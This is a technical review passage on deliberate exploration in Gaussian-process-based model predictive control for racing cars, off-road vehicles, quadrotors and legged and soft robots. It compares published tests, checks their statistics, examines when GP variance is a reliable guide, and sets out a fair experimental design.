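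A soft penalty is the weakest of the three because it discourages the controller from breaking a limit but does not prevent it. Tonini and colleagues add one so that their optimiser always returns an answer, even when no input satisfies the safety condition. Suppose the ordinary input is 0, safety requires an input of at least 1, and the controller minimises $u^2+\rho s$, where $s$ is the shortfall. With $\rho=1$, it chooses $u=0.5$, which leaves a shortfall of 0.5. With $\rho=2$ or more, it chooses the safe input. But if the actuator cannot exceed 0.8, a shortfall of at least 0.2 remains no matter how large $\rho$ is. The theorem of Tonini and colleagues therefore covers only states in which the shortfall can be zero.

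## Whether deliberate exploration has improved control in tests

A racing team that uses laps for exploration needs faster laps in return, and a more accurate model does not guarantee them. Some tests measure only the model. *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2025) measured the benefit of five exploratory drives by the GP's total variance along a separate test path, which fell after each drive. In an exact GP with fixed kernel settings, extra data cannot increase the variance, so some decrease was likely wherever the vehicle went.

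Other tests compare lap times, tracking errors or success rates, but few of them change nothing except the exploration.

### Ranking states by closeness and uncertainty

Benciolini and colleagues have the car explore while it tracks its planned lap. MPC normally steers towards the planned state, but during exploration the software replaces that target at every control step with a state where the GP is less certain.

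Before the lap, the software lists candidate combinations of sideways speed, rate of turn and steering angle that span the range in earlier data. It also computes the GP variance at each one, giving more weight to the errors that matter most for tracking. During the lap, it ranks the $n$ candidates in two ways. The closeness rank $D$ runs from 1 for the candidate farthest from the planned state to $n$ for the closest. The variance rank $V$ runs from 1 for the lowest variance to $n$ for the highest. The new target is the candidate with the largest value of

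$$\alpha V + (1-\alpha)D,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Here are the scores for an example with five candidates:

| Candidate | $D$ | $V$ | Score, $\alpha=0$ | Score, $\alpha=0.4$ | Score, $\alpha=6/7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | **5** | 3.4 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | **3.6** | 3.14 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | **4.43** |

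With $\alpha=0$ the car stays as close to the plan as it can. With $\alpha=0.4$ it makes a small detour to a less certain state, and with $\alpha=6/7$ it heads for the most uncertain candidate, which is also the farthest away. In this example, the car chooses candidate 5 whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.6.

Ranking is fast and doesn't require putting distance and variance on a common scale. But it ignores the size of the differences, so the car would make the same detour whether the highest variance were 1% above the lowest or a hundred times the lowest. Exploration therefore doesn't fade as the GP learns, as it would with a bonus proportional to the variance, so the engineers have to reduce $\alpha$ themselves.

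Benciolini and colleagues also changed which measurements the GP keeps. It stores at most 2,000, not much more than one lap produces. A new measurement enters the set only if the GP's variance there is above the median for the stored points, and once the set is full, it replaces the stored point with the lowest variance. The baseline, an earlier racing loop by Su and colleagues, picked its training points at random.

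### Lap times in Gran Turismo Sport

The time trial used an Audi TT Cup on the simulator's Tokyo Expressway track. The car drove one lap without a GP, then seven with a GP that was retrained after each lap. Benciolini and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 6/7 on the first of these seven laps, 5/7 on the second and zero on the rest. They had intended to reduce it gradually over all seven, but the stored data hardly changed after the first few rounds of exploration.

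The exploring car was slower than the baseline on its first two laps. From the third lap on, it was faster on average and its times varied less between repeats. Benciolini and colleagues ran three repeats of each method because network delays between the computer and the PlayStation made the results vary slightly. With only three repeats, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so small differences in lap time are hard to establish.

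As the model improved, the predicted lap time went up, and the gap between predicted and actual times narrowed. Benciolini and colleagues explain that the planner had been proposing laps the real car could not drive. The main error that exploration corrected was therefore optimistic. Correcting the pessimistic kind of error that causes a stall would lower the predicted time instead. The car got faster in the trial, but the results give no sign that exploration uncovered a line the old model had rejected.

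Besides exploring, the new controller selected its data differently from the baseline and tightened the track constraints, which the baseline did not do. The time trial did not include a version with both of these changes but no exploration, so it also cannot separate the effect of exploration from theirs.

Exploration also had an advantage in the test of model accuracy, because the test data resembled an exploratory lap more than a fast one. Benciolini and colleagues measured prediction errors on data from a run in which the car repeatedly swerved away from the centre line.

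The safety margins were also small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for a Gaussian error, because the constraint required only a 60% chance of staying within each track limit. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real car would need wider margins, which would leave less room for exploration.

### Racing against an opponent

Benciolini and colleagues also tested the method on simulated miniature cars racing head to head. The opponent blocks the controlled car by copying its sideways movements. The GP predicts the opponent's next move, including its reaction to the controlled car.

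The baseline GP learned from 500 earlier runs, or about 5,000 measurements. The exploring car started with data from 20 runs, spent ten minutes testing the opponent's reactions with $\alpha=0.9$, and collected about 600 measurements. It then retrained its GP once and raced with exploration switched off. A third GP, trained on only the most diverse of the baseline's measurements, separates the effect of data selection from that of exploration. Benciolini and colleagues tested this GP's predictions but did not race with it.

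| Result | Baseline | Data selection only | Data selection and exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, 1 step ahead (m) | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Prediction error, 9 steps ahead (m) | 0.119 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
| Mean overtaking time (s) | 12.77 | not raced | 12.44 |
| Standard deviation of overtaking time (s) | 4.35 | not raced | 5.04 |
| Races with a track-border contact, out of 100 | 2 | not raced | 5 |

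Exploration more than halved the prediction error nine steps ahead, which matters because the controller plans ten steps ahead. Data selection alone slightly increased this error, so the improvement came from the new data.

The racing results are much less clear. The exploring car overtook 0.33 s sooner on average over the 93 tracks where neither version touched the border. If the two sets of races are treated as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 0.69 s, twice the difference. Both versions raced on the same tracks, so a track-by-track comparison could be more precise, but it can't be calculated from the separate averages and standard deviations. The border contacts are also inconclusive, because a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time if both versions were equally likely to touch the border.

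The opponent can also hinder exploration by moving with the car when the car goes to an unfamiliar position. Their relative position then stays the same, and the car learns nothing new. If this continues for several steps, the software reverses the closeness ranking, which sends the car towards a very different position.

### Drifting after ordinary learning had converged

In *Learning to Drift in Extreme Turning with Active Exploration*, Wu, Hu and colleagues controlled a car sliding through a sharp corner. On the first lap, MPC used only the physics model. They then added a GP correction, repeated the lap until the results converged, and only then began to explore different cornering speeds. This order strengthens the test because it shows what ordinary laps could achieve before exploration began.

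| Mean lateral error (m) | Physics model only | With GP, after convergence | After exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2.50 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| One-tenth-scale car | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Exploration reduced the remaining error by 27% in simulation and 29% on the real car. The error in tracking the target speed also fell, by 10.6% in simulation and 7.2% on the car.

These gains have several possible causes. In a steady slide, the radius of the turn is the speed divided by the rate of turn, so a car that runs 0.5 m wide while turning at 1 radian per second can tighten its line by slowing by 0.5 m/s. Wu and colleagues used this relationship to choose the speeds to try, so each candidate speed was already an attempt to correct the car's tracking error. At the end, the car used both the best cornering speed it had found and a GP trained on more data.

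The GP variance may have contributed little. The software balances variance against distance from the current target when it picks the next speed, but it eventually tries every speed on the list, so the variance affects only their order. Going through the same list from slowest to fastest would probably have produced similar data.

A follow-up test could separate these causes by running the old and new GPs at both the old and new cornering speeds. If the old GP showed most of the improvement at the new speed, the gain would come mainly from tuning the speed, not from a better model. The test should also compare lap times, because a car can follow a line more accurately and still take longer.

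### Uncertainty alone did not help off-road

Aoki, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison of exploration rules in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*. A simulated vehicle had 10 s to reach a goal while learning how the terrain affected its motion. At each control step, the controller simulated 32 random variations of its plan over the next 4 s, then combined them, giving more weight to those that scored better.

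One controller learned passively with a GP. A second favoured plans with high total variance, and a third favoured plans that would provide the most joint information, which avoids counting neighbouring measurements twice. The new method instead looks for measurements that would be useful later in the same plan. Let $p$ be a state in the first 1.5 s of the plan and $q$ the state near its end. If $\Sigma$ is the GP's current covariance, a measurement at $p$ would reduce the variance at $q$ by

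$$\frac{\Sigma(q,p)^2}{\Sigma(p,p)+\sigma_n^2}.$$

The reduction is large only if the two states are within about one length scale of each other. The controller adds up these reductions over the two learned errors and combines the results for several early states. It then multiplies the total by a weight that is larger for plans with a lower task cost, so it gives little weight to an uncertain route that leads away from the goal.

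All the controllers drove the same vehicle and simulated the same number of plans, and those with a GP used the same GP settings. Aoki and colleagues tuned them on separate maps and then ran each one 135 times, in one test with frequent model updates and in another with infrequent ones.

| Controller | Reached goal, frequent updates | Reached goal, infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 82.2% | 82.2% |
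| Passive GP | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Bonus for variance | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Bonus for joint information | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Later usefulness, no task weight | 77.0% | 67.4% |
| Later usefulness with task weight | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| True dynamics | 100% | 100% |

Neither general bonus consistently improved on passive learning, but the task-weighted method clearly did. With infrequent updates, it succeeded in 38 runs where passive learning failed and failed in one where passive learning succeeded. Removing the task weight eliminated this advantage.

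Passive learning was a weak baseline, however, because it did worse than no learning. Aoki and colleagues suggest that a GP with poor coverage can make predictions less accurate than those of the physics model alone. Compared with no learning, the task-weighted method gained 9.6 and 13.3 percentage points, about half its advantage over the passive GP. It also didn't make successful drives faster, with a median time difference of zero in runs where both it and the passive controller reached the goal.

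The test is less informative about repeated laps because each controller learned during a single short drive. It could not show whether the passive GP would improve over many runs and then level off. The terrain effects were also synthetic, and the measurements had no noise.

### A quadrotor with one unknown parameter

*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a quadrotor with an unknown drag coefficient that had to reach a goal among obstacles. It compared no learning, passive learning, a weighted bonus for information, and its own method, which explores only if it can verify that the manoeuvre is safe and that the predicted extra cost stays within a fixed limit.

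| Obstacle layout | No learning (s) | Passive learning (s) | Weighted bonus (s) | Budgeted exploration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.68 | 10.78 | 13.98 | 9.96 |
| 2 | 16.00 | 11.76 | 11.96 | 11.64 |
| 3 | 15.94 | 11.70 | 11.92 | 11.54 |

Most of the time saved came from passive learning, which saved between 4.2 and 7.9 s. Budgeted exploration saved only another 0.1 to 0.8 s. The controller with the weighted bonus reduced the uncertainty about drag the most in every layout, but it arrived later than the passive learner each time.

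Exploration could add little in this problem because drag acts whenever the quadrotor moves. An ordinary flight therefore already reveals the one unknown number, and passive learning removed at least 98% of the initial uncertainty. Budgeted exploration used none of its allowance in the first layout and at most about 6% in the others, so the informative manoeuvres it chose were predicted to worsen performance very little.

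For the same reason, exploration could add little in Baltussen and colleagues' mass-and-spring test. One lap covers only a small part of what a GP model of a racing car must learn.

### Gains on legged and soft robots

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence from a physical robot that chosen data can be more useful than random data, in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*. They estimated the mass, balance and motor behaviour of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, carrying a 4.7 kg load. They first fitted a simulator to data from hand-designed motions. They then searched for commands that would make the robot's motion depend strongly on the remaining unknowns, collected new data and refined the fit. Finally, they trained controllers in the improved simulator and ran them on the real robot.

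The table gives the robot's errors as a share of the error with the original, uncorrected simulator.

| Task | After hand-designed motions | After active exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following tilt commands | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The refined simulator used a second round of data, so these figures alone do not show that choosing the data carefully helped. But for the forward jump, Sobanbabu and colleagues also tried a second round with random commands. After active exploration, the robot missed its target distance by 3.6 cm, a smaller miss than with random commands or no second round. The commands chosen by active exploration produced faster motion and more gaits that demand high torque.

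The tilt task suggests that such exploration is most useful when hand-designed motions provide little information about the parameters that matter for a task, which is probably why those motions had barely improved tilting. The method also avoided erratic movements by varying the commands to an existing walking controller instead of driving the motors directly. But it estimates a limited set of physical parameters, so its success does not show that GP variance would guide exploration equally well.

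Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, tested broader exploration on a soft robotic arm that bends by air pressure. They used OpAx's optimistic search for information, with ensembles of neural networks instead of GPs, and compared it with random inputs and with H-UCRL, which had trained only on reaching a nearby target.

All three methods reached the nearby target about equally well. For a target at the edge of the arm's range, general exploration worked best. Over 20 random targets, its largest error was 4.7 mm, compared with 49.4 mm for H-UCRL. The results come from three repeats of each method.

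In tests on a simulated arm, general exploration reduced the model's prediction error over the whole workspace by a factor of 14 relative to H-UCRL, but the two methods performed similarly on the nearby target. The extra accuracy helped only when the arm had to go elsewhere. For some harder movements, general exploration did better even on the task H-UCRL had trained for, including making a simulated fish swim to a target and a simulated leg hop. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to coordinated movements that a narrower search can miss.

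None of these comparisons included a controller that only repeated its best current plan. H-UCRL already explores, and random inputs are a poor substitute for normal operation. On the simulated arm, random inputs tended to cancel out and leave the arm near its resting position, and they gave worse results on the distant target even with five times as much data.

*Experiment Design with Gaussian Process Regression with Applications to Chance-Constrained Control* (2025) compares exploration with data from ordinary control. Each method added one experiment to data from five random trials, and the researchers then designed a controller and checked whether it kept the risk of violating its constraints within 25%. Over 1,000 possible outcomes, the controller met this limit more often after the exploratory experiment than after one that followed the optimal control plan, even when that plan could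 react to measurements along the way. The test compares final controllers after equal numbers of experiments, but a single added experiment cannot show whether repeated ordinary runs would have caught up.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of exploration in a racing loop would start with ordinary laps and continue until neither the plan nor the measured lap time had changed by more than normal variation for several laps. The engineers would then copy the model and its data, and continue in three ways:

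- The first car keeps driving the best-looking lap.
- The second explores for a fixed number of laps and then returns to exploitation.
- The third makes random deviations of similar size for the same number of laps, then also returns to exploitation.

Comparing the first two cars would show whether exploration ends the stall, and comparing the second and third would show whether the GP variance guides exploration better than chance. If a purely passive controller is still improving, the engineers have started the comparison too early. Ordinary data can also help. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *MAP2* that a one-tenth-scale car drove faster laps with a controller that includes a GP correction learned from driving data, without a separate exploration method.

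All three cars need the same total number of laps, the same limit on stored measurements and the same rule for selecting them. The planner, kernel, constraints and computing time should also be identical. If the engineers want to test a new selection rule too, they should run every car with both the old and the new rule. Exploration must be off in every car for the final comparison, because a deliberate detour would worsen a car's result even if its model were better.

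None of the tests above meets all these conditions. Wu and colleagues let passive learning converge first, but then gave only the exploring car more laps and a new speed. Aoki and colleagues kept the conditions equal, but their drives were too short for passive learning to level off. Benciolini and colleagues gave both racing loops the same number of laps but changed the selection rule and the constraints.

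The results should also include the time lost while exploring. If exploration slows two laps by 2 s each and then saves 0.3 s per lap, the car needs 14 more laps to recover the lost 4 s. With only ten laps left, it would lose time overall, even though its final lap was faster. Crashes and track-limit violations during exploration should be counted for the same reason.

Detecting a small gain takes many races. Given the variation in overtaking times that Benciolini and colleagues found, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.33 s at the usual 5% significance level would require two independent sets of about 3,200 races each. Racing both controllers on the same tracks from the same starting positions can reduce this number. If their times had a correlation of 0.9, about 350 pairs of races would be enough.

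The engineers should also run the test from two starting models, one that overestimates the car's grip and one that underestimates it. Ordinary laps tend to correct an overestimate without exploration, so starting from an underestimate is the better test of whether exploration helps.

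## Whether Gaussian-process uncertainty is a reliable guide

Exploration guided by a GP assumes that high posterior variance marks a place worth measuring. This assumption can fail because the variance is wrong, or because it correctly reflects a gap in knowledge that does not matter for control.

How accurate the variance must be depends on its use. If a controller goes wherever the variance is highest, the variance only has to rank locations correctly, so multiplying every standard deviation by ten would not change the controller's route. Optimistic planning and safety margins also require accurate magnitudes.

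### Kernel settings learned from narrow data

The GP in the braking example has a length scale of 1, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.99 s at point 2 after the first lap at point 0. If an engineer sets the length scale to 4, that standard deviation is only 0.47 s, although the car has never braked at point 2. A rule that ends exploration once every standard deviation is below 0.5 s would stop after one lap. An optimistic controller would still try point 2, partly because the longer length scale also lowers the predicted mean there from 9.93 to 9.56 s.

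The effect on safety is more serious. When a GP modelled the distance to the edge of the track, the first safe step was 0.47 length scales long. With a length scale of 4, the controller would classify every braking point up to 1.9 as safe after one lap, even if braking between 0.8 and 1.3 took the car off the track.

A wrong length scale can also change how candidates rank by variance. For example, suppose a GP has two inputs, speed and steering, each with a true length scale of 1. One candidate differs from the only measurement by 1 in steering, and another differs by 0.5 in speed. With the true length scales, their variances are 0.63 and 0.22. If the engineer uses a length scale of 4 for steering, the first candidate's variance falls to 0.06, and the controller explores the second candidate instead.

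Fitting the settings by maximum marginal likelihood does not reliably prevent these errors. Suppose the true length scale is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 s, and the car brakes at point 0 on one lap and at 0.2 on the next. The two lap times will usually be similar, and in about 56% of cases a length scale of 4 will have a higher marginal likelihood than the true value. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that short and long length scales often fit a small data set equally well, so the most likely value can be too long. The marginal likelihood can also have several local optima, and Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the result may depend on where the search starts.

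In the hilly-terrain example of Schoellig and colleagues, the error band widened across the gap in the data when the settings were fitted by marginal likelihood. With wrong settings, the predictions in the gap were biased and overconfident.

The kernel settings can also determine whether exploration works. In the known-square test by Reichel and Hirche, the planner that minimised the remaining variance over a fixed horizon learned almost nothing at the median of the 15 settings, but it reduced the model error by 3.0 at the upper quartile. The settings affected both the planned route and the fit to the resulting data, so these figures do not separate the two effects.

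Even so, researchers often fit the settings once and then freeze them, as Jagdt and colleagues did in their pendulum test. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) also keeps fitted settings fixed when it computes its error bounds. This simplifies the proofs, but settings fitted to data from a small starting region determine how uncertain the model is everywhere else. An engineer can refit the settings as the data spread out, or treat them as uncertain.

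### What error bounds can and cannot repair

A uniform error bound limits the model's error at every input at once, with a chosen probability. It usually has the form $|g(z)-\mu(z)|\le\beta\,\sigma(z)$. For an ordinary GP, Jagdt and colleagues give the multiplier as

$$\beta = B+\frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{2\left(I_n+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}.$$

Here $B$ limits the complexity of the unknown function, $R$ limits the noise, $I_n$ is the information in the data, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. For ten widely spaced measurements with $\sigma_n=0.1$, $I_n$ is about 23. With $B=2$, $R=\sigma_n$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is then 9.2, whereas the usual value is two or three.

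Scampicchio and colleagues note that such bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown and that engineers typically choose $\beta$ by rule of thumb. Recent work tries to tighten the bounds. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives a tight worst-case bound for noise with known limits. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) describes existing bounds as often conservative or unstable, and avoids some of the loose constants that simplify proofs.

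A better $\beta$ improves safety margins, but it does not change how inputs rank by variance, because the same multiplier applies at every input. It also cannot reliably correct a wrong length scale, because the standard bound assumes the kernel settings are right.

Capone and colleagues drop that assumption. They start with a prior distribution over the length scales and use the data to find a range that contains the true values with, for example, 95% probability. They then calculate the standard deviation with the shortest length scales in this range. If the range in the braking example ran from 1 to 4, the standard deviation at point 2 would return to 0.99 s.

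The full theorem also needs a larger multiplier. With one input and length scales between $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell_{\max}}{\ell_{\min}}}\left(\beta+\frac{2\|\mathbf y\|}{\sigma_n}\right).$$

The second term in the brackets accounts for how the posterior mean changes with the length scale. For ten measurements of size 1, with $\sigma_n=0.1$, $\beta=2$ and length scales from 1 to 4, the multiplier is about 130. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical values are very large. In their tests they used a margin of 1.41 standard deviations for every method, so the guarantee does not apply to those tests.

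The table shows how often test measurements fell outside this margin. The "averaged" GP combines predictions from many kernel settings, weighted by how plausible each setting is.

| Data set and training points | Ordinary GP | Averaged GP | Shortest plausible length scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality, 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
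| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | not computed | 1% |

If the errors followed the model's own Gaussian distribution, about 16% would fall outside the margin. The ordinary GP was therefore extremely overconfident on the robot arm, and nearly twelve times as much data hardly helped. On wine quality it was too cautious, and the new method was even more cautious. Noise in the test measurements may explain part of the high rates for house prices.

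These tests split each data set at random, so most test points probably had training points nearby. A controller that explores needs good error estimates far from its data, where they are harder to make. Capone and colleagues' control experiment comes closer to testing this. A simulated robot arm had only ten training measurements, and its controller used stronger feedback where the standard deviation was high. Over 100 simulations, the new method kept the tracking error within the target, and the other two GPs did not.

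But using the shortest plausible length scale can make the variance less useful for exploration. If the range started at 0.25, the standard deviation would be almost exactly 1 s at both untried braking points. This would correctly represent how uncertain the predictions were, but it would give the controller no basis for choosing between them.

### Edges and irrelevant regions

Even with correct kernel settings, the variance tends to be highest at the edges of the domain. In the earlier example of five points in a row, measuring the second and fourth points leaves a variance of 0.63 at each end and 0.36 in the middle, so the next measurement is taken at one of the ends.

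The problem grows with the number of inputs. If each input's range is divided into ten cells, 49% of all cells lie on an edge with three inputs and 67% with five. In racing, the edges include states that combine extreme sideways speed, rate of turn and steering. Benciolini and colleagues' list of candidates includes these states because it contains every combination of the chosen input values. Ranking candidates by closeness to the planned lap counteracts the problem, but less so when the weight on exploration is high.

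The usual remedy is to choose measurements that reduce the variance over the whole domain. This was not enough in most of Reichel and Hirche's tests, where the choice of planning horizon often mattered more.

GP uncertainty also does not show which regions matter for a fast lap. Benciolini and colleagues acknowledge that exploration based on it tends to spread measurements evenly, whereas the goal is to drive well. They weight the variance by tracking cost, but this does not give regions the fast lap uses more weight than regions it never enters. In Aoki and colleagues' off-road test, bonuses for general uncertainty did not consistently improve on passive learning, while a weight for task cost did.

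### Features the car cannot control

A model's inputs can include quantities that the controller cannot change. In Benciolini and colleagues' races against an opponent, the GP predicts the opponent's next move from nine inputs. The exploring car can influence four: its own speed and heading, and its distance from the opponent along and across the track. It cannot choose the opponent's speed or heading, or the curvature of the track at three points ahead.

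Suppose the data contain few tight bends and the cars are on a straight. A candidate that includes a tight bend has high variance, so the software selects it. The car can copy the candidate's position and speed but not the bend, so it may end up in a situation the GP already predicts well.

Benciolini and colleagues avoid this by using only candidates that differ in features the car can influence. This also shortens the list, since with five values per input, nine inputs give almost two million combinations and four give 625. The argument for this restriction is sound, but they did not test its effect separately.

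### Missing states and changing systems

The variance cannot show that the model lacks an important input. Benciolini and colleagues take the GP's inputs from the bicycle model, which does not include the car's roll or pitch. Two moments with the same sideways speed, rate of turn and steering angle are therefore the same input to the GP, even if the car is leaning differently.

For example, suppose the prediction error is $+1$ when the car leans one way and $-1$ when it leans the other, with both equally common. The GP treats the difference as noise. With a prior variance and a noise variance of 1, a hundred measurements reduce the standard deviation of the unknown function to 0.1. An exploration rule would then classify the state as well known, even though every prediction is still wrong by about 1.

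Benciolini and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding earlier observations to the inputs so that the model can infer the missing states. Exploration would then have to cover a much larger space, because adding one earlier value of each of the three inputs makes six inputs. If each input spans ten length scales, the number of cells rises from a thousand to a million.

Iten and colleagues pointed out that a system that changes over time causes a similar problem, because the variance stays low around outdated measurements. Benciolini and colleagues' rule for selecting data adds to this risk because, unlike an earlier method, it doesn't remove older points first. They made this change to keep the diverse data from the exploratory laps, which makes sense only if the car and the opponent stay the same.

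To detect a change, the controller has to monitor its prediction errors as well as its variance. Benciolini and colleagues propose exploring again when the errors grow, but warn that two cars using this strategy against each other could reach a deadlock.

### Approximations change where the controller explores

Controllers often limit or summarise the data to keep a GP fast enough. When the software deletes a measurement, the variance around it rises again unless other measurements are close by, so an exploring car may return to a place it has already tested. Benciolini and colleagues' limit of 2,000 stored points is enough for three inputs, but with five inputs, those points could occupy at most 2% of the 100,000 cells, and the rest would stay uncertain however far the car drove.

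They also use the stored data to decide when to stop exploring. They stop once the data set rejects most new measurements, because this shows that the new data add little variety according to the kernel. If the length scale is too long, exploration can stop too early.

Sparse approximations replace the full data set with a small number of representative points or functions. The effect on the variance depends on the method:

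- In the type of sparse GP that Baltussen and colleagues use, the variance returns to its prior value far from the representative points, even if the car took measurements there. They limit the problem by spacing their four points along the predicted path.
- In a regression on a fixed set of local, bump-shaped functions, the variance instead falls to zero where none of the functions reaches. The controller would then treat completely unknown territory as known.
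- Jagdt and colleagues' sums of waves repeat with a period 1.2 times the width of the domain. Opposite edges therefore count as only 0.2 widths apart, and if the length scale is long enough, a measurement at one edge also lowers the variance at the other. Jagdt and colleagues show that the resulting error shrinks quickly as the period grows.

Many GP-based MPC schemes hold the variances from the previous plan fixed while they optimise the next one. If the previous plan went left, where the standard deviation was 0.2, a candidate that goes right is also assigned 0.2, even if the standard deviation there is 0.8. An exploration bonus based on these variances is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice. Baltussen and colleagues' controller avoids this problem but is too slow to run in real time.

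Benciolini and colleagues' method is faster, but it does not update the candidates' variances until the lap ends. The car can therefore aim for the same uncertain state several times in one lap, even though the first visit provides most of the information.

### Neural-network ensembles

An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The disagreement between their predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty. This disagreement depends on the measured values, so a surprising measurement can increase it, whereas it cannot increase the uncertainty of a GP with fixed settings. Ensembles also handle large data sets and many inputs more easily than GPs.

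But the networks may agree on a wrong prediction where they have no data, and a small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of its spread. The standard deviation of five predictions drawn from a Gaussian distribution can easily be anywhere from 35% to 167% of the true value. In 2026, Schoellig and colleagues still considered it a non-trivial problem to get reliable uncertainty estimates from neural networks, including ensembles.

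Ensembles can still guide useful exploration. In Zheng and colleagues' 2025 tests on a soft robotic arm, ensemble-guided exploration produced a model that worked over much more of the arm's range than one trained for a single target. Those tests did not include a GP, so they do not show which method guides exploration better. An ensemble would not solve the problems of uncontrollable features and missing states either, because those come from the choice of inputs.

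### How to test a variance before relying on it

The most direct test of the model's uncertainty is to predict an exploratory lap before retraining on it. With noise variance included in the predicted variance, about 68% of the errors should be within one standard deviation and 95% within two. Engineers should check this separately for places near the old data and far from them. The intervals in Tonini and colleagues' first three rounds would have failed this test. Consecutive measurements are strongly correlated, so a lap with 1,600 measurements provides far fewer than 1,600 independent checks.

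If the intervals are too narrow everywhere, engineers can widen them with conformal prediction, which sets their width from errors on data the model has not seen. Scampicchio and colleagues recommend it as a fast method that assumes no particular error distribution. It still requires new errors to resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the car enters a new region.

Engineers can test whether errors tend to be larger where the predicted standard deviation is higher by grouping places by predicted standard deviation and comparing the average error size in each group. Comparing single pairs of places is not enough, because even when the predicted standard deviations are correct, a place with twice the standard deviation of another has the larger error only about 70% of the time.

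The length scale should be tested separately, because it determines how far from a measurement the model is expected to improve. In the braking example, the lap at point 0 removes 78% of the variance at point 2 if the length scale is 4, but only 2% if it is 1. After retraining on several new measurements, engineers can compare the predicted and actual reductions in squared error at nearby places. They should also recalculate the exploration targets with several plausible length scales. If the targets change each time, the variance is not yet a reliable guide.

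Finally, the car should return to states where the GP has many measurements and a low variance. If the errors there are larger than the noise level measured in steady, repeated driving, missing data are probably not the cause. Errors that grow from lap to lap suggest the system is changing, while errors that depend on the preceding manoeuvre suggest the model is missing a state variable.
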